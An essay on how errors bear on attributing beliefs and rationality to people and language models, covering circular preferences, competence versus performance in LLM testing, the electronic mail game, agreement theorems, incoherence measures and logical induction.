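### Which errors count against a mind

We can't tell from an error rate alone whether something has beliefs. A system that chose the sensible action 30 percent of the time would do worse than chance if it always had two options, but three times better than chance if it had ten. Even rare slips can ruin nearly every long task, so a record of failed tasks may come from a reasoner that gets almost every step right.

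We learn more from the pattern of errors. Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, imagines an organism that does what best serves its desires 95 percent of the time and otherwise acts at random. We would explain its behaviour by its beliefs and desires, plus some noise. The same goes for people whose judgement follows known biases. Goldstein argues that language models' errors are of neither kind, because they come from how the models choose words.

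Suppose a model is uncertain how to rank three options, and its probabilities are as follows:

| Order of preference | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40% |
| B, C, A | 20% |
| C, A, B | 20% |
| C, B, A | 20% |

Someone asks the model, in separate conversations, to choose between two of the options at a time. If it always gives its most probable answer, it picks A over B, because the orders that put A before B have a total probability of 60 percent. For the same reason, it picks B over C and C over A. It then has the same circular preferences that troubled Davidson. A trader could charge it a small fee for each swap until it held the option it started with. The arithmetic is the same as in the voting cycles that Gehrlein simulated.

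Goldstein overstates the result in calling such failures inevitable. If the model gave any one order a probability above 50 percent, it would follow that order every time and there would be no circle, though Goldstein expects models to be generally too uncertain for this. Goldstein also accepts that a model can avoid such failures within a single conversation, where it has access to its earlier answers and can keep to them. The believer might then be what Goldstein calls the agent of the context, which lasts only as long as the conversation, rather than the underlying model.

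People can have circular preferences too. Kenneth May reported in 1954 that when 62 students compared three imaginary marriage partners, 17 of them preferred the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. May's explanation was that each partner beat the next on two of three qualities: intelligence, looks and wealth. If that is right, the circle came from a kind of majority vote inside each student, much as in Goldstein's model, and not from random slips. Nobody doubts that the students had preferences, even though 17 of them had circular ones.

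Goldstein can reply that the probabilities of words explain *everything* a model says, so beliefs aren't needed to explain any of it. But a complete account of a chess computer's circuits would also explain its every move, and Dennett's opponent could still predict the capture of the queen without that account. Goldstein's more promising suggestion is to measure how often models are incoherent. If they were coherent as often as people are, that might be enough for them to count as having beliefs in the everyday sense.

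### One failure, two readings

A wrong answer can mean that a system lacks an ability or that something stopped it from using it. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between humans and machines should respect this distinction between competence and performance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) restates the point with a test of whether a subject understands that other people can have false beliefs. On such a test, a model that can't give its answer in the required format may still assign the highest probability to the right answer.

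*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) argues that researchers usually recognise that a model can succeed without the ability being tested, as a student can by cheating, but overlook that it can fail despite having the ability, as a student can by panicking. A model can fail in this way because the test demands an irrelevant skill, because it has too little room to work through the intermediate steps, or because something else it has learned interferes with a sound method.

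Their best example is a dispute from 2023 and 2024 about letter puzzles. If ABC changes to ABE, then MNO should change to MNQ, because the last letter moves forward two places. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models did at least as well as the average person on puzzles like this. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did much worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's team replied that the shuffled version requires counting places in an unfamiliar sequence, which language models of the time did badly for reasons unrelated to analogy.

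An invented example shows how one could test the two readings. In an alphabet that runs X, L, W, J, Y, R, N, K, U, A, if XLW changes to XLY, then RNK should change to RNA, because A comes two places after K. A solver that answers RNU has seen that the last letter moves forward but has miscounted by one. A solver that answers RNM has gone back to the ordinary alphabet, which is better evidence that it hasn't grasped the task. One could also print a number beside each letter. If the errors then disappeared, counting was the obstacle, but if they remained, that would support Lewis and Mitchell's reading.

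Webb's team did something similar with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code, and reported that it could solve shuffled puzzles. This favours the performance reading, because the code could do the counting but the model still had to identify the rule that the last letter moves on two places and write it into the program. Lewis and Mitchell could answer that a general ability for analogy consists in applying familiar relations to unfamiliar orders, so a model that needs help with this lacks part of the ability. The two sides then disagree more about what to call the ability than about what the model can do.

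Excuses for failure need a limit, or no failure would ever count as evidence that an ability is missing. Millière and Rathkopf treat a demand as irrelevant only if it makes performance worse and is separate from the ability being tested. A tester may therefore remove an obstacle, for example by giving an anxious student a quiet room, but may not supply the ability itself, as giving the student the answers would.

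### Are people judged by the same rule?

People who took the shuffled test could look back at the printed alphabet whenever they liked. If they had been required to hold it in memory, many would have failed, but nobody would have inferred that they couldn't reason by analogy.

Millière and Rathkopf describe an even clearer mismatch in how people and language models were tested. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than the models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with one clause nested inside another, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty." But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had seen no examples. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts, they did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

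The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the term *anthropofabulation* for judging other minds against an inflated picture of our own. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of expecting near-perfect grammar from a model while dismissing people's grammatical errors as slips. It would be consistent to excuse errors caused by passing disturbances in both people and models, or to count the errors of both. Either approach requires giving people the same task as the model, under the same conditions, and recording how often they make errors.

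## When a conclusion survives small errors

People and machines both make errors. An argument about an error-free reasoner therefore applies to either only if its conclusion still holds when the reasoner makes some errors.

A conclusion is *robust* if, for any tolerance one chooses, there is an error rate above zero below which the conclusion holds to within that tolerance. Suppose the conclusion concerns a quantity *V*, such as a payoff or a probability, and let *V*(*e*) be its value when the reasoner errs at rate *e*. The conclusion about the ideal reasoner is robust if

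$$\text{for every } \tau>0 \text{ there is an } e_0>0 \text{ such that } |V(e)-V(0)|\le\tau \text{ whenever } 0 \le e<e_0.$$

The absent-minded driver's payoff meets this condition because a driver who fails to recognise the second exit 1 percent of the time loses only 0.03 on average.

The definition applies only to a specified task, because errors add up as a task gets longer. No error rate above zero is low enough for tasks of every length, so a claim about 100 steps can be robust while the same claim about any number of steps is not.

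Some conclusions, such as the claim that a robot could not possibly have miscounted its marbles, fail if the error rate is above zero. Others don't depend on a perfect reasoner. For example, the man in Searle's Chinese room understands no Chinese whether he remembers the rulebook perfectly, badly or not at all.

### The electronic mail game

Ariel Rubinstein published an example of sudden failure in 1989. The version below uses invented figures and follows the steps that *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) sets out for two generals planning an attack.

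Alice and Bob must each decide whether to invest in a project. There is a 95 percent chance that the project is sound, and only Alice learns whether it is. If both invest in a sound project, each gains 1. Anyone who invests alone or in an unsound project loses 10, and anyone who doesn't invest gets 0. Investing therefore makes sense only for someone who is at least 10/11 (about 91 percent) sure that the project is sound and that the other person will invest too.

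If the project is sound, Alice's computer sends a message to Bob's. Bob's computer confirms it, Alice's confirms the confirmation, and so on, all automatically. Each message has a 1 percent chance of being lost, so eventually one is lost and the exchange stops. Alice and Bob can each see how many messages their own computer has received.

If it were common knowledge that the project was sound, both could invest, since each would be right to do so if the other did. But with this unreliable line, neither will invest, however many messages arrive:

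1. If the project is unsound, Alice doesn't invest.
2. If Bob has received nothing, either the project is unsound or the first message went missing. The chance that it is unsound is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01), or about 84 percent, so Bob doesn't invest.
3. Suppose the project is sound but Alice has received no confirmation. Either the first message or Bob's reply went missing. The first is slightly more likely, at 1/(2 − 0.01), or about 50.3 percent, because the reply can go missing only if the first message arrived. If Bob received nothing, he won't invest. Alice is therefore less than 50 percent sure that he will, and she doesn't invest either.
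4. Suppose Bob has received one message and no more. By the same calculation, it is 50.3 percent likely that Alice never received his confirmation, in which case she won't invest. So Bob doesn't.
5. The same reasoning applies to two messages, three messages and any larger number.

After 17 messages each, Alice and Bob both know that the project is sound, both know that they both know it, and so on through many levels, yet neither invests. With a perfect line, they could each gain 0.95 on average. With a line that loses one message in a hundred, they gain nothing, and a line that loses one in a million is no better, because the chance in step 3 never falls below 50 percent. The conclusion that they can coordinate is therefore not robust. Unlike the marked agents who speak only when certain, Alice and Bob would need only 91 percent confidence to invest.

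### Common near-certainty

In *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, Monderer and Samet (1989) replaced knowledge with high-probability belief. Suppose each person in a group gives a fact a probability of *p* or more, is at least that confident that the whole group does the same, and so on through every further level. The fact is then *common p-belief* in the group. When *p* is close to 1, we can call this common near-certainty.

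Their work implies a result about coordination, which Morris and Shin state for games with finitely many players and choices. If each person's choice in a plan is strictly the best one for them when the others keep to the plan and the payoffs are common knowledge, then there is some *p* below 1 for which the plan still works when the payoffs are only common *p*-belief. For Alice and Bob, any *p* above 10/11 is enough.

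In the mail game, Alice and Bob never reach common *p*-belief for any *p* of 50 percent or more. They are both nearly sure that the project is sound once Bob has received a message. But they are not both nearly sure *that they are both nearly sure* until Alice has received a confirmation, because until then she thinks it more likely than not that Bob has heard nothing. Each further level requires another message, so no finite number of messages is enough for common near-certainty, which requires every level.

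A single message with no reply works better. Alice is 99 percent sure that it arrived, and if it did, Bob is certain that the project is sound and knows how confident Alice is. So whenever the message arrives, both are at least 99 percent sure that it has. Each is therefore at least 99 percent sure that the other is at least that sure, and so on through every level, so both can invest.

In *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, Morris (1999) shows that people can even lose common near-certainty by learning more. If neither Alice nor Bob learned anything about the project, each would be 95 percent sure that it was sound and would know that the other was equally sure. That is enough for both to invest, although they would lose 10 whenever the project was unsound. The table gives the best average gains they can get when each acts in their own interest.

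| What Alice and Bob learn | Alice's average gain | Bob's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Both always learn whether the project is sound | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Alice learns it and sends one message, with no reply | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Alice learns it and the computers exchange endless confirmations | 0 | 0 |
| Neither learns anything | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Common near-certainty is one of the ways to approximate common knowledge. Alice might be 99 percent sure that the project is sound and 99 percent sure that Bob thinks so, but only 98 percent sure of both together. Morris proves that, for this reason, definitions that are equivalent when people are certain can differ when they are only nearly certain. An event can meet one definition of "almost common knowledge" nearly all the time without ever meeting another.

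Whether people need common near-certainty depends partly on their motives. Suppose Alice and Bob could commit beforehand to a rule under which she invests whenever the project is sound and he invests whenever he receives a message. They would do as well with a single message as with endless confirmations. Without that commitment, Alice would be tempted to break the rule when no confirmation came. Morris and Shin point out that computer programs usually follow the rules their designers give them, so coordination is easier for them than for people with competing interests. Coordination also becomes easier if Alice and Bob share the losses when only one invests. Each then needs to be only 10/21, or about 48 percent, sure that the other will invest, and step 3 no longer follows.

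Common near-certainty is not always enough for a conclusion to survive small errors. In another of Morris and Shin's examples, two friends want to meet on a long street, at an open-air bar at one end in dry weather or at an indoor restaurant at the other end in wet weather. Each tries to stand as close as possible to where the other will be. One friend can see the weather herself, while the other relies on a forecast that is right 99 percent of the time. Suppose his dry-day and wet-day spots are a full street apart. Because his forecast might be wrong, her best spots are only 98 percent of a street apart. His best response is to move his spots to 96 percent of a street apart, and the gap keeps shrinking with each further response. The only plan that neither would want to change is to ignore the weather and always meet in the same place. If they could stand only at the two ends, they could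 follow the weather.

### Players who don't follow the argument to the end

The failure in the mail game also relies on the idealisation that Alice and Bob reason correctly, are each certain that the other does, are certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. In *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, Lederman (2017) argues that we should give up this assumption. In experiments with similar games, many people coordinate after a few messages. Lederman finds it hard to call them irrational, because it makes sense to expect any sensible person to go ahead after three messages, and so to go ahead too. He proves that two rational generals can both attack without common belief that they will, as long as their belief in each other's rationality stops at some finite level, however high.

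An original calculation with Alice and Bob shows how little irrationality is needed for them to invest together. Suppose each invests after receiving at least three messages. If Alice has received three, Bob must have received at least three, so she can be certain that he will invest. If Bob has received four, Alice must have received at least three, so he can be certain too. Investing is a mistake only when Bob has received exactly three, because Alice is then more likely than not to have received only two. This happens in about 1.8 percent of cases. If Alice expects Bob to make this one mistake, the two can successfully invest together about 89 percent of the time.

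Other errors make almost no difference. Suppose everyone knows that one person in a hundred invests as soon as there is any sign that the project is sound, while the rest reason perfectly. At each step from the third onwards, a perfect reasoner would still be at most about 50.3 percent sure that the other person would invest, so the argument would still hold. The result here depends on the kind of error, not on how often people make it.

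### Agreement between people who can't say everything

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that perfectly rational people who start from the same probabilities cannot agree to disagree. Suppose Alice and Bob have seen different evidence about whether it will rain. If their current estimates are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal, even if neither knows what evidence the other has.

This conclusion weakens gradually. Morris reports that Monderer and Samet showed that if the two estimates are only common *p*-belief, they can differ by at most 2(1 − *p*), and that Zvika Neeman later reduced this bound to 1 − *p*. With *p* at 99 percent, Alice's and Bob's estimates can differ by no more than one percentage point. Someone who will tolerate a difference of τ therefore needs a *p* of at least 1 − τ, as the definition of robustness requires.

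Alice and Bob still have to reach that position. They could take turns announcing their estimates, each revising after hearing the other, but the conversation might last absurdly long. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, expected this to explain why honest, rational people disagree, and proved instead that the conversation can be fairly short. For the two to come within ε of each other with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the number of messages they need is at most of the order of

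$$\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon^2}.$$

To see why, let *a* be the estimate Alice has just announced and *b* Bob's revised estimate. Bob now knows *a* as well as his own evidence, so over all the cases in which Alice would announce a given figure, his revised estimates average out to that figure. It follows that

$$\text{average of }(b-a)^2 \;=\; \text{average of } b^2 \;-\; \text{average of } a^2.$$

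If the two differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, the average squared estimate rises by at least δε². The same happens when Alice revises in turn. The average squared estimate can't exceed 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such rises. To agree within ten percentage points 90 percent of the time, Alice and Bob need on the order of 1,000 messages at most, no matter how much each of them knows. Aaronson shows that two-bit messages are enough.

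Limits on computing power are a bigger obstacle. If the state of the world consists of 10,000 yes-or-no facts, a perfect reasoner has to consider 2<sup>10,000</sup> possibilities. Aaronson's limited agents estimate their answers from random samples instead. A tiny error in an estimate could change the message an agent sends, so the agents add random noise to their messages to hide such errors. Even an observer with unlimited computing power could hardly tell their conversation from one between perfect reasoners. But the time the agents need grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is a billion for the tolerances above. Aaronson accepts that this is not practical.

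Suppose Bob thinks there is a 5 percent chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice tells him she thinks it is 90 percent. If both were perfect reasoners with the same starting probabilities, she should expect him to move, on average, to 90 percent. In real conversations, people usually expect a friend to move a few points at most. Such people are not near-ideal in the sense that Aaronson's theorem requires, so the theorem doesn't imply that they will agree.

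Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, obtain the same bound from a much weaker assumption. In their example, a doctor and a predictive model exchange estimates about a patient each day and later learn the outcome. Each must be *calibrated*. For example, on the days when the doctor estimates 70 percent right after the model estimates 60 percent, the outcome must occur 70 percent of the time. Perfect reasoners with correct starting probabilities meet this condition, but simple algorithms can too. Over a long enough run of days, the two agree within ε after at most 1/(δε²) rounds of exchange on all but a share δ of days, and their estimates become more accurate with more rounds.

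Two people can agree and still be wrong, or fail to use everything they know between them. Suppose Alice has seen one fair coin land and Bob has seen another, and someone asks them how likely the coins are to match. Both say "50 percent", so they agree immediately, even though together they know the answer. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists as an open question when the estimate that two people agree on is approximately correct.

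### When curing one error makes things worse

A robust conclusion holds for reasoners close enough to the ideal, but a step towards the ideal need not be an improvement. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster made a similar point in 1956 with their *theory of the second best*. If an economy cannot meet one of the conditions for the best outcome, meeting all the others may not be the best it can do. For instance, breaking up a monopoly normally raises output and lowers the price, but if production causes pollution that nobody can stop, the extra output may do more harm than good.

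Suppose a robot counting the 40 marbles in a bowl counts one twice and skips another, so it still reports 40. If an engineer fixes only the skipping, it will report 41, and if she fixes only the double counting, it will report 39. Either fix alone makes the answer wrong, and the robot needs both to reach 40 by counting correctly.

How often this happens depends on how regular the errors are. Suppose the robot double-counts one marble in a share *a* of bowls and skips one in a share *b*, independently. Its total is right when it makes both errors or neither:

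$$P(\text{right total}) = (1-a)(1-b)+ab.$$

Suppose a reasoner counting the items in a bowl sometimes skips one and, independently, sometimes counts one twice. If it makes both errors, they cancel and the total is still right. If it makes each error in 10 percent of bowls, it gets the right total 82 percent of the time, and fixing the skipping raises this to 90 percent. If it makes each error in 90 percent of bowls, it is also right 82 percent of the time, but fixing the skipping lowers this to 10 percent. Fixing only one error is therefore usually safe when errors are rare and independent, but risky when the reasoner depends on one regular error to cancel another.

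### Becoming less incoherent

Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel have shown that some steps towards an ideal do bring steady gains. They studied *coherence*, the requirement that a person's confidence in different statements obey the laws of probability. Someone who is 60 percent sure that it will rain and 60 percent sure that it won't is incoherent, because the two figures should add to 100 percent. That person would consider 60p a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and also for one that pays £1 if it doesn't. Buying both costs £1.20 and returns £1, whatever the weather.

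In 2018 De Bona and Staffel argued that people who can't become fully coherent can still get part of the benefit of coherence if they reduce their incoherence in a suitable way. The table shows this for the rain example. Inaccuracy is the sum of the squared differences between each degree of confidence and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower scores are better.

| Confidence in rain / no rain | Certain loss on the two tickets | Inaccuracy if it rains | Inaccuracy if it stays dry |
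|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 60% | 20p | 0.520 | 0.520 |
| 55% / 55% | 10p | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 50% / 50% | None | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 60% / 40% | None | 0.320 | 0.720 |

The direction of a change in confidence matters as well as its size. Someone who moves from 60/60 straight towards 50/50, the nearest coherent position, loses less money and becomes more accurate whatever the weather. Moving to 60/40 would also make them coherent, but less accurate than before if it stays dry.

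These results are compatible with the robot's miscounts, because "closer to the ideal" is not precise until we say how to measure the distance. De Bona and Staffel measure how far a person's whole set of beliefs is from a coherent one. Fixing the robot's skipping brings it closer to the ideal if we count its faults, but further away if we measure the error in its total.

### Logical induction

Coherence also requires certainty about every logical truth, so it includes a form of logical omniscience. *Logical Induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, describes an algorithm that approaches this ideal over time. Each day the algorithm assigns probabilities to a finite number of mathematical statements, while an ordinary program adds the theorems it proves to a list.

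The algorithm has to meet a standard based on betting, as in the example of the tickets on rain. Imaginary traders can buy and sell tickets that pay £1 if a statement is true, and the algorithm's probabilities are the prices. The algorithm is a *logical inductor* if no trader using a reasonably fast method of calculation can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If it kept pricing a statement and its negation at 60p each, a trader could sell both tickets for a guaranteed profit of 20p, again and again. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm prevents this by simulating more and more traders and setting prices that leave them almost nothing to gain.

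If the axioms are consistent, it follows that:

- The probability of each statement settles towards a final value, and the final values obey the laws of probability.
- The final value is 1 for every theorem and 0 for every statement that the axioms refute. It lies strictly in between for statements that the axioms neither prove nor refute.
- The algorithm can learn patterns faster than it can prove their instances. If a fast program lists only theorems, one for each day, the probability that the algorithm gives to each day's theorem on that day approaches 1, even if the proofs are far too long for it to have found by then.

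It can also give sensible probabilities to statements it has not had time to check. For example, it learns to give a probability of about 10 percent to the claim that a particular distant digit of pi is a 7, if no fast method can predict such digits better than chance.

These guarantees hold only in the limit. On any given day, the algorithm may give a simple theorem a probability of 3 percent, or give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 120 percent. Each statement's probability eventually stays within any chosen tolerance of its final value, but no program can work out for every statement the day after which this holds. If one could, we could wait until that day and use the probabilities to separate the provable statements from the refutable ones, which logicians have proved no program can do for a consistent system with enough arithmetic. The algorithm is also far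 too slow to use in practice. Garrabrant and colleagues showed that a machine can approach logical omniscience, but not that any machine will come close to it by a given time.

### Are ideal standards worth having?

In *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, Carr argues that it can make sense to call logical omniscience a standard of rationality even if nobody can achieve it. Carr's reason is that "ought" always means doing the best one can in given circumstances, and we can choose which circumstances to treat as fixed. For example, Kerry ought to return her library books by six o'clock. But given that it is 5.40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true, and both rely on the same library rules. Similarly, you ought never to forget any of your evidence, but if you do forget some, your beliefs ought to fit the evidence you remember.

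Carr also argues that standards for limited reasoners depend on convention. We usually excuse people for a poor memory or slow calculation but blame them for bias or overconfidence, although many of these faults are equally common and people can reduce some of each kind. We also reject some perfectly reliable ways of reasoning. Lagrange proved in 1770 that every whole number is the sum of four squares. Suppose a fictional Lagrange jumps straight from the axioms of arithmetic to this theorem. His inference can't lead from truth to falsehood, but most people would call it a lucky guess. An ideal reasoner could make the same inference without fault. Carr concludes that only the ideal standard is free of convention, and that a complete theory of how limited people should reason must include it.

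Critics object that everyone fails such a standard. Solaki and colleagues quote Daniel Kahneman's complaint that defining rationality as coherence is "impossibly restrictive", since no finite mind can follow all the rules of logic. They prefer standards that people can meet. Carr can accept those standards too, because they cover what to do once we treat our limits as fixed.

Carr also discusses Amartya Sen's objection to ideal theories in political philosophy. Sen argues that we can compare two options without knowing the ideal, just as a hiker can tell which of two nearby mountains is higher without knowing which is the highest in the world. This seems right, and Carr's own view partly supports it, since she denies that the second-best way to reason must be the one closest to the best. On her account, the ideal determines only which way of reasoning is best. Comparing two imperfect reasoners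 requires something more, such as De Bona and Staffel's measures of incoherence.

Baker argues in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect* that some ideals are impossible. Several philosophers hold that what you ought to do is whatever a perfectly rational and all-knowing version of you would do or advise. But such a being would already know everything it was ever going to do, so it could not sensibly engage in the deliberation that was supposed to give its choices their authority. Baker adds that defenders of the theory can't simply exclude the being's future choices from its knowledge as irrelevant, because those choices may affect how it responds to other facts. The argument doesn't apply to logical omniscience by itself, because someone who knew every theorem of arithmetic could still deliberate about whether to take an umbrella.
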